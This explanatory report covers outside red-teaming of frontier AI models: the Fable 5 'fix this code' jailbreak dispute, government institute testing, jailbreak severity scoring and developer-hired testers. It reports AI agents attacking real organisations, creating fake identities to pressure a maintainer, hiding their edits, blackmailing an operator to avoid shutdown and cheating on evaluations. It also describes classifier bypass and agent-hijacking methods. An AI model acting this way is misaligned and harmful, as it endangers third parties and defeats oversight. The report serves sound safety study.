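Even so, Amazon acted more independently than most of the testers Anthropic had hired. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic asked for this test, set its scope or paid for it, and Anthropic didn't control who heard about the result. Kahn notes that Amazon's reason for testing the safeguards is unclear.

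Amazon is a large shareholder in Anthropic and would normally not want the company's main product withdrawn, so its report is more credible than the same report from a rival would be. But Amazon also sells to governments, and Herrera and Nolan think Jassy almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. They could not establish whether he expected the call to lead to export controls. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

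Amazon did not publish the report, which is the larger problem for outsiders. They had to rely on summaries from Anthropic, a reviewer Anthropic had chosen, and officials defending their own decision.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's main defence is that it deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block more than they needed to. Borderline requests are hard to classify, so the company also blocks some that are probably harmless. It calls these the safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore only have received an answer to a request within that margin, and gained nothing dangerous.

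Anthropic's safeguards for Fable block harmful requests and also some harmless requests on closely related subjects. Anthropic calls a jailbreak *minor* if it only gets answers to those harmless requests, *narrow harmful* if it only gets a specific piece of harmful information, and *universal* if it works for nearly all the harmful requests the safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. At the end of June, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable and considered every jailbreak reported by then to be minor.

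Anthropic also argues that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter calling for an end to the controls, though Moussouris, who signed it, acknowledges that the other signatories hadn't read Amazon's report.

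Moussouris goes further than Anthropic and says that "fix this code" did not bypass a guardrail. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, which Moussouris calls the most valuable thing AI can do for them. On this view, Fable should have accepted both requests, including the first, which it refused.

Anthropic chose Moussouris as the reviewer, and officials distrusted that choice. Kahn cites an Axios report that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". But she also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, and she later criticised Anthropic's changes to the safeguards. Her review reads as the opinion of someone who has long opposed restrictions on security tools, rather than as a favour to Anthropic.

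### The case that the safeguard failed

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, describes the episode differently. Its newsletter *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says that the jailbreak let Fable search for vulnerabilities and that the safeguards "were supposed to block that type of use". An earlier newsletter, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, points out that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release. If people can easily get past Fable's safeguards, Fable foreseeably poses the same danger.

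The Amazon technique was a jailbreak by the ordinary definition. Fable refused to look for security flaws, the researchers reworded the request, and Fable found them. Anthropic itself calls it a "reported bypass". Moussouris has a good case that the original refusal wasn't sensible, but that is a separate question from whether the technique was a jailbreak.

The exploit demonstration is harder for Anthropic to explain. In early July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's classifiers should and shouldn't block. The classifiers should allow Fable to fix simple flaws. Finding flaws that other models can also find is in a low-risk category, which the classifiers often block as part of the safety margin. But exploit development is in a high-risk category, and Anthropic says it blocks "the automatic generation of exploits". A demonstration of how to exploit a flaw seems to belong in that high-risk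 category, not in the safety margin. Weaker models succeeded at the same task, which suggests that the demonstration did little harm, but does not show that the safeguard worked as intended.

The comparison with weaker models is also limited because Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. If these were easy to find, a weak model could match Fable on them even if Fable would do far better on harder code. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. The comparison therefore supports Anthropic's claim that the report exposed no unique abilities, but it is weak evidence that the same technique would never expose any.

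A better test would give Fable software containing flaws that other models miss, ask it to fix the code, and record whether the classifiers intervened. No public account of the dispute describes such a test. The government had no public evidence that "fix this code" unlocked the abilities that Sacks compared to a weapon. Kahn notes that the technique did not get Fable to link several flaws into a complete attack, the ability that had made Mythos notable.

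### The new classifier

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

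By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence that the classifier would block variations. Anthropic also says that when the technique gets through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. The first prediction was too strong, unless variations turn out to work easily, but the second was right. Moussouris calls the result "friendly fire" in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* and argues that it does the most harm to organisations that will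 never qualify for Mythos.

US CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong", but does not say how many attacks they tried, what access they had or whether the new version did better. The Center for AI Safety reports that officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, which would explain why CAISI did not give its own account.

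If Anthropic's summary is accurate, government testers thought highly of the same safeguards that their department had treated as inadequate. Both views could be right, because a safeguard can resist most attacks and still have one weakness that anyone can find by accident. In that case, CAISI's praise doesn't resolve the concern that led to the controls.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that the industry needed a common way to rate jailbreaks, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with the list of blocked uses. The scale runs from CJS-0 ("None") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and each level is several times more serious than the one below.

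Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria. If it scores zero on the first, capability gain, they stop and assign it CJS-0. Otherwise the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

The table applies the draft to Amazon's report, first using Anthropic's account of the facts and then using the account of a critic who shares Sacks's concerns. The ratings are illustrative.

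| Criterion | Question | Anthropic's account | A critic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Zero: weaker models found the same flaws | Medium or high: it gives access to a model that is better at finding flaws than any other |
| Breadth | On how many different targets and tasks does it work? | Not counted | Medium: it worked on several flaws, in old code and new |
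| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack? | Not counted | Medium: one short request, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Not counted | Full score: any programmer might type those words |
| Result | | CJS-0 | CJS-1 or higher |

Nearly all of the disagreement is in the first row, capability gain. Anthropic could accept the critic's other three ratings and still arrive at CJS-0. To score capability gain, an assessor has to decide whether to count only what the researchers got from the model or also what somebody else could get with the same technique. Under Anthropic's draft, the score depends on how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker, which favours the first reading. The critic's rating requires the second, and depends on an experiment that Amazon doesn't appear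 to have done.

Discoverability causes a different problem, because Amazon's finding qualified for both a zero and a full score until the press printed the three words. A technique gets zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and a full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, because Anthropic assumes in the draft that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak today would get CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but a safeguard can fail completely and the failure can still get the lowest rating if a competitor's model offers the same help. A low score is therefore not evidence that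 the safeguard worked.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

Anthropic changed its definition of a jailbreak during the dispute. In the week of the launch, it told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak had to give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. By 30 June it accepted that getting a harmless answer past the classifiers was also a jailbreak, though a minor one. The second definition is better because it separates whether the safeguard failed from how much the failure matters. But Anthropic published its detailed list of blocked uses only after the dispute, so outsiders testing Fable in June could not use it to tell whether a finding was inside the margin.

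A developer has good reasons to rate the severity of a jailbreak itself, since it knows what the classifiers are for and can quickly compare a finding with what other models do. But it also has an interest in a low rating. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he complains that developers listen to jailbreak reports but contest their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable's cyber safeguards, but Anthropic still reviews the submissions itself.

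In June the government replaced the developer's judgement with its own, but did not publish its standard either. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That standard concerns the model's abilities rather than the jailbreak, so a small flaw in Fable's safeguards could justify controls while a much larger flaw in a weaker model's would not. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some AI exports may need restricting, as saying that such decisions require "clear rules and consistent standards".

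The Frontier Model Forum has since taken up the work on a common scale. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Forum was proposing a rating system modelled on CVSS, the scale security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The proposed system covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble criteria in Anthropic's draft. The Forum is the developers' own industry body, so the companies whose safeguards are being tested are also writing the scale.

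A shared scale should at least make it harder for a developer to change its definition after a bad result, and it could make claims in system cards easier to interpret. For example, if "critical" means the same in Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 as in the July draft, finding no "critical severity jailbreak" rules out only CJS-4.

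## Government institutes with special access

The British and American governments each run an institute that attacks AI models with the cooperation of the companies that build them. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute, UK AISI, in November 2023. It has about 100 employees and £360 million of public money, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Star. The same article puts this year's budget for the American institute, US CAISI, which is part of NIST, at about $10 million. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so the testers don't rely on developers for their pay, but they do rely on them for access.

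### Voluntary agreements

Neither institute is a regulator, so both need the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with both by 2025. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Experts from other government agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

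NIST doesn't separate measurements of what a model can do from attacks on its safeguards, so few of the 40 may be red-team exercises in the narrow sense. UK AISI does both. Its attacks are meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure, according to *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The second purpose explains why the institutes take their findings to the developer first.

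### What the testers receive

Testing often starts before the model is released. The developer supplies an early version with prototype safeguards, and usually a "helpful-only" version, which has had little or no training to refuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that testers can develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Testers can also measure how much ability a jailbroken model keeps by comparing it with the unprotected one.

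Anthropic also gave the institutes the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and the detailed list of prohibited requests. It let them see the classifiers' scores as they attacked. Suppose a classifier blocks any message it scores above 0.5. If rewording a message lowers its score from 0.98 to 0.6, an ordinary user sees only a second refusal, but a tester who can see the scores knows that the rewording nearly worked and can make more changes like it.

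OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access. The testers could read the written reasoning of one safeguard, an AI model that judges whether a conversation breaks the rules. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company also switched off individual safeguards on request so that the testers could attack the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning their accounts.

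The testers report what they find, the developer changes the safeguards, and the testers attack again. OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week from May to August 2025, and Anthropic was in daily contact with its government testers at critical times. This cycle is much faster than when an outsider reports a flaw and waits, but the results are hard to apply to real attackers, who have none of this access.

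### Weaknesses in Claude's classifiers

In September 2025, Anthropic described five kinds of weakness that the two institutes had found in its Constitutional Classifiers. The institutes had tested the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which newer models have since replaced.

The simplest attack was a false note in the text saying that a human had already reviewed it, which could get a message completely past the classifiers. The testers also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and swapped characters. In other attacks, they broke a harmful phrase into harmless-looking pieces and scattered them through a longer text. They built an automated system that started with a weak jailbreak and improved it step by step until it was universal.

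The remaining weakness the testers found, which had the largest effect, was a universal jailbreak that encoded the whole harmful exchange so that the classifiers didn't recognise it. Anthropic decided that blocking this one attack wasn't enough, so it rebuilt its safeguard architecture. The result was probably the exchange classifier, which checks the question and the answer together.

A bug bounty might have turned up the false note about human review, since anyone could try that attack. The attacks tailored to the classifiers' design probably depended more on the documents and scores the institutes had received. Anthropic considers the two kinds of testing complementary, with bounties bringing in many varied reports and expert teams finding subtler problems.

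In its account, Anthropic does not say how long each attack took, which institute found it or how well the fixes held up. It does say that the testers found some weaknesses after the safeguards were in use. Customers had therefore been relying on classifiers with flaws that a capable attacker might also have found.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's best-known finding concerns ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. The agent operated a computer on the user's behalf and could use websites where the user had logged in. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version.

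CAISI's testers found two ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, with help from the agent itself. At first they thought the product's other security measures made both flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which hostile content takes over an agent's behaviour, and got past OpenAI's AI-based protections. The complete attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to take control of the computers the agent could reach during that session and to impersonate the user on other websites.

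OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Google asked Nassi and colleagues for 90 days to deal with their malicious calendar invitations, though those attacks affected several products and may have been more complicated to fix.

A test of the language model alone would have missed this attack, and so would a conventional security review that dismissed the two flaws as harmless. CAISI succeeded because its team included specialists in both fields. Independence from OpenAI probably mattered less here than skill and early access to the system's design. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the figure of about 50% is based on.

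UK AISI's work for OpenAI in the same months focused on biological weapons and led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the reports concerned settings in the product rather than the model or the classifiers. These settings let harmful text go in or come out without any safeguard checking it.

UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many alarms while the testers were developing them. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary customer who tried the same thing.

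### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI has tried to measure this kind of progress by timing how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The testers needed about 10 minutes to get the earlier model to answer a range of requests about biological misuse, and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to do the same with the later one.

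The two times partly measure different activities. On the earlier model, the testers found and applied an attack that was already public. On the later one, no known attack was enough, so they had to invent one. The jump therefore shows mainly that the easy attacks had stopped working. That is an improvement, especially against amateurs, whom UK AISI expects to need far longer than its experts. But another six months of work would not necessarily multiply the time by 40 again.

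Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls the time needed to jailbreak a model "a pretty rough metric". In one example Davies gives in *State of Jailbreaks*, a single model took about 5 hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. In another, the latest models from two developers took about 30 minutes and 5 hours. A company can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards while users post screenshots of its model's harmful answers on a subject the company protected less.

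The testers' skill also changes. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. If the testers were better by the time they attacked the later model, the 7 hours understate how much the safeguards had improved. However, the figures measure whether the model complied with harmful requests, not whether its answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

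By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The institute attributes differences in the systems' resistance to attack mostly to how much work developers put into defences. Across the models in its 2025 contest with Gray Swan, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

UK AISI argues that an extra 7 hours is worth having even if experts can break every safeguard, because safeguards give governments and companies time to prepare. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so an ability that only the best-protected models have today will eventually be available in models with weak protection or none. Good safeguards on the leading models delay the point at which criminals can use that ability cheaply. This argument holds only if governments and companies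 do prepare, and they may not have long, since the institute put the lead of closed models over open ones at four to eight months.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Claude Mythos and OpenAI's models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access, according to The Star, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. UK AISI found further improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. One of its simulations is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours, and models from Anthropic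 and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

This evaluation measured ability and gave no indication of how hard the model would be to jailbreak. It did give outsiders a source other than Anthropic for checking the company's main reason for withholding the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 two months later. UK AISI got hacking advice out of it within hours but had not found a universal jailbreak by launch.

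UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, according to OpenAI's system card. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including some in which the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it sent UK AISI had a configuration problem. The institute therefore could not verify that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that check.

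For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first attacked its own safeguards, using more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks while the safeguards were on. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, the model completed none of the tasks with the same jailbreak.

UK AISI nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, as OpenAI acknowledges in the system card for GPT-5.6. It often needed only hours. Some of the jailbreaks worked on long agent tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked on fixes for each reported jailbreak, but the institute expected to find more like them.

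Skill and method are the more likely explanations for this result. Better access can't explain it, because OpenAI knows at least as much about its own safeguards as it tells the testers. An automated search explores the kinds of attack its designers thought of, and the drop from 10% to zero applies only to the one jailbreak that OpenAI had already found. An outside team starts from different ideas, so even a company with enormous resources has good reason to use outside testers.

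| Model | Subject | Expert time needed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed earlier model | Biological misuse | About 10 minutes | Attack already public |
| Unnamed model, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | New attack |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours | Worked on every request supplied |
| GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Often within hours | New jailbreaks in every round |

The 2026 figures are for hacking and the earlier ones are for biology, so the fall from 7 hours to 6 doesn't mean that safeguards got worse. Six hours on hacking may even be an improvement, because safeguards outside biology had usually been much weaker.

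OpenAI has since replaced both models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6, based on internal and external testing. The overview doesn't report how long any outside tester took to jailbreak the model.

### What the institutes can't do

The main limit of a voluntary arrangement is that an institute can't delay a release. UK AISI could ask for a working copy of GPT-5.5's final safeguards, but it couldn't hold the model back until it got one. It told OpenAI to expect more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and the model still went on sale. A developer can also decline to take part. The Star notes that the institute's researchers aren't told how the leading models are trained, even though developers give them deep access in other areas.

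A second limit is how little the institutes publish. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's own announcement each ran to a few paragraphs and referred readers to the companies' websites for the findings. The public therefore had to learn from the companies about flaws that government employees had found in those companies' products. The companies named the products but said little about how hard the safeguards had been to break. Three months later, UK AISI published how long safeguards had taken to break but didn't name the models, explaining that it wanted to show trends rather than compare particular models or developers.

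UK AISI has a good security reason not to name the models, since attackers would then know to target the one that took 30 minutes. But a hospital or bank choosing between two models would also want to know which took 30 minutes and which took 5 hours, and anonymity shields the developer of the weaker model from customer pressure. Anonymity may also make developers more willing to cooperate. The 2026 system cards are an improvement because OpenAI attached its name to the six-hour figure, but OpenAI still decided what went into them. UK AISI also keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies.

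UK AISI publishes findings that developers may not welcome. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both statements could be true, because OpenAI summarised a wide range of tests and UK AISI looked at one kind of behaviour, but OpenAI's summary alone would not have led readers to expect UK AISI's result.

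Public employment removes one conflict of interest but not all. UK AISI recruits from the companies it tests, and staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, far less than some of them could earn in industry. A tester who hopes to return to industry has a reason to stay on good terms with the developers. The institute has taken the problem seriously in at least one case, when its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The company was then worth a small fraction of what it is now.

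CAISI is also closer to politics. The administration's AI plan tasked it with protecting American companies from security risks, and NIST renegotiated its older testing agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. Although CAISI is independent of the developers, officials reportedly told it in early June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations, so Anthropic, rather than CAISI, summarised CAISI's view of Fable's safeguards.

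### The July 2026 incident

Testers who work with unprotected models can also cause harm themselves. In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent has to break into to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models through 122 attempts. The developers' cyber classifiers were off and the agents had open internet access, because the institute wanted to see the most the models could do.

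According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and used.

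The most serious case involved an agent that tried to get an open-source software project to accept malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm.

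The agents had been working since 25 July, and nobody had been watching the test itself as it ran. The institute noticed on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

UK AISI admits to several mistakes. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. The instructions didn't forbid the agent to deceive people or act against outside targets. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. These mistakes don't explain everything, since some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions.

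The incident followed several warnings. In April, the institute reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed test environments) had worked out the organisation's name and a staff member's identity. In an earlier test, GPT-5.6 had responded to an impossible task by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at UK AISI. A week before the incident, the institute wrote that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. By then, the risk of giving a persistent agent a difficult task and an open connection was foreseeable, although the use of fake identities and pressure on a stranger was not.

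UK AISI describes this as behaviour it exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation". "Controlled" is too generous, because the institute had given the agents internet access, which let them reach the maintainer without breaking out of their sandbox. A volunteer's caution stopped the worst attack, and the institute itself credits "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

Developers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Governments are therefore not necessarily worse at testing than companies. Anyone who receives a model without safeguards becomes responsible for containing it, so each new outside tester adds another place where containment can fail. Developers could use this as a reason to give outsiders less access, although the UK AISI incident also revealed something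 useful about Mythos 5.

The institute has since begun restricting internet access in its cyber ranges, monitoring tests as they run, and checking that tasks can be solved as intended. When it reported the incident, it could not yet tell whether the agent had identified its targets as real. In October, AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 behaved this way.

UK AISI investigated its own failure and wrote the public account, much as a developer does in a system card. It said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out what the review would cover.

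## Testers whom the developer invites or hires

Apart from the government institutes, most outsiders who test a model before release are invited by its developer. OpenAI has run such a programme since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and has published some of the contract terms.

### How OpenAI chooses and equips its testers

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans a campaign. OpenAI's staff first decide which subjects to test, based on early results, past problems and the abilities they expect the new model to have, and then recruit people with expertise in those subjects. They gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power when testing GPT-4, but were more concerned about disinformation and bias in images for DALL-E 3. The recruits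 can be individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms.

OpenAI recruits outside testers partly according to where it already expects trouble, although outsiders are most useful where the developer doesn't know what to look for. It tries to compensate by letting testers suggest new subjects and giving some of them very open instructions. People testing the voice version of GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, a fault that a list of expected risks could easily have left out. Other testers got sexual images out of DALL-E with "visual synonyms", descriptions of other things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against these prompts before release.

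The version of the model that testers get also affects what they can find. An early version without safeguards is awkward to use and differs from the final product, and even a nearly finished one may lack the monitoring and account bans that customers will face. Testing before release therefore always involves some guesswork about what customers will get.

Testers may work through the API, the ordinary product, or a special website that shows several answers side by side. OpenAI asks them to record each prompt and answer, the type of harm, how serious it is and why they think so. It can then turn their findings into automated tests for later models, which makes more use of an expert's time.

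### What outside assessments are for

A year later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described three other kinds of outside work. In the first, an organisation evaluates a model using its own methods. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, outsiders tested how well it could hack, plan laboratory work and work alone on long tasks, and whether it would deceive people. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model and some of its own results. The cybersecurity and biology testers got versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

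The second kind is a review of OpenAI's methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous someone could make it by retraining it for biology or hacking. Few outsiders have the equipment for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outside reviewers to criticise the design and results. It changed the experiment in response, and published which recommendations it had rejected and why. Reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment, but they depend on the developer to show them all the results.

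In the third kind, specialists try the model on work from their own field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts used a helpful-only version to work through dangerous scenarios they had devised and rated how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming because the experts were judging the model's usefulness rather than attacking particular safeguards. Their ratings are informative but indirect, since an expert has to guess where a novice would get stuck.

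The Frontier Model Forum gives similar reasons for using third parties: they can confirm a developer's own findings, make them more robust by using other methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Independence matters most for confirmation, which is worth much less if the developer can stop the tester from publishing a disagreement. A virologist who fills a gap in the developer's knowledge is useful even as an employee.

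OpenAI has since also opened some of its internal controls to outside researchers, who reported gaps in autumn 2026 in how it monitored its own AI agents.

### Pay and permission to publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please OpenAI, though an assessor may still hope for another contract.

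Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI, which reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it has published give it more power than that. One excerpt requires assessors to submit their work for written approval before publication, and lists no grounds on which OpenAI may or may not refuse. The same excerpt treats results from unreleased models as confidential. Another clause makes the assessor's own work and the contract's terms confidential.

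A further, looser excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a product without this approval, and most of its confidentiality duties end after two years. But OpenAI doesn't release its helpful-only models, so it most tightly controls the results of the testers with the deepest access.

Some testers do get permission to publish. OpenAI lists reports by METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on o1, all published after its review. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the clauses, which let readers see how much control it has, but readers can't tell how often it has used that control to block a report or change its wording.

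### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models are now obsolete. The companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so that these wouldn't interrupt the tests. The results therefore reflect how each company had trained its models more than they reflect the finished products.

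OpenAI found that Claude did slightly better than o3, and much better than OpenAI's other models, when a user's request conflicted with the instructions of the business running the system. Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

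Anthropic concentrated on misbehaviour such as flattering users, helping them cause harm and undermining oversight. It judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because they often helped simulated users with plainly harmful projects, including synthesising drugs and planning terrorist attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

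A rival developer has the skill and equipment to test a model thoroughly, doesn't need the developer's fees, and benefits from finding problems, though that benefit might also lead it to exaggerate them. Even an honest rival's tests may favor its own models, because it wrote the tests while developing those models. OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models much better.

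Both companies published results that made the other look good, so crude bias seems unlikely. They may have been too polite, since each knew the other was about to publish a report on it. Access between rivals is also fragile. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in a dispute over its terms of use, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

### What went wrong in Irregular's tests

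Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a Tel Aviv security company that tests the hacking abilities of models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Investors put $80 million into it in September 2025, at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). In 2026, models from all four companies broke into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests.

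The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The developers had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do.

Irregular's post-mortem of 14 August, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes in detail one scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee get into a company's database. The model has to explore the network, find private keys, extract the data and avoid detection, which can take hundreds of steps. Irregular invented the company's name and believed nobody was using it, but it matched a real internet domain.

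That would have been harmless in a sealed environment, but the test machines were connected to the internet. A model that couldn't reach its simulated target could find the real company online and attack it instead.

The instructions made this more likely. Irregular says the instructions included the internal addresses where the model should find its target. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The prompt also told Claude, wrongly, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude therefore had some reason to treat anything it could reach as part of the exercise.

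It is less clear why the connection was open. Irregular calls it unintentional, and Anthropic attributes it to both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically had internet access. If so, the problem may have been less that someone chose the wrong setting than that the companies hadn't established what it should be. Either way, checking the connection before the tests began would have exposed the mismatch.

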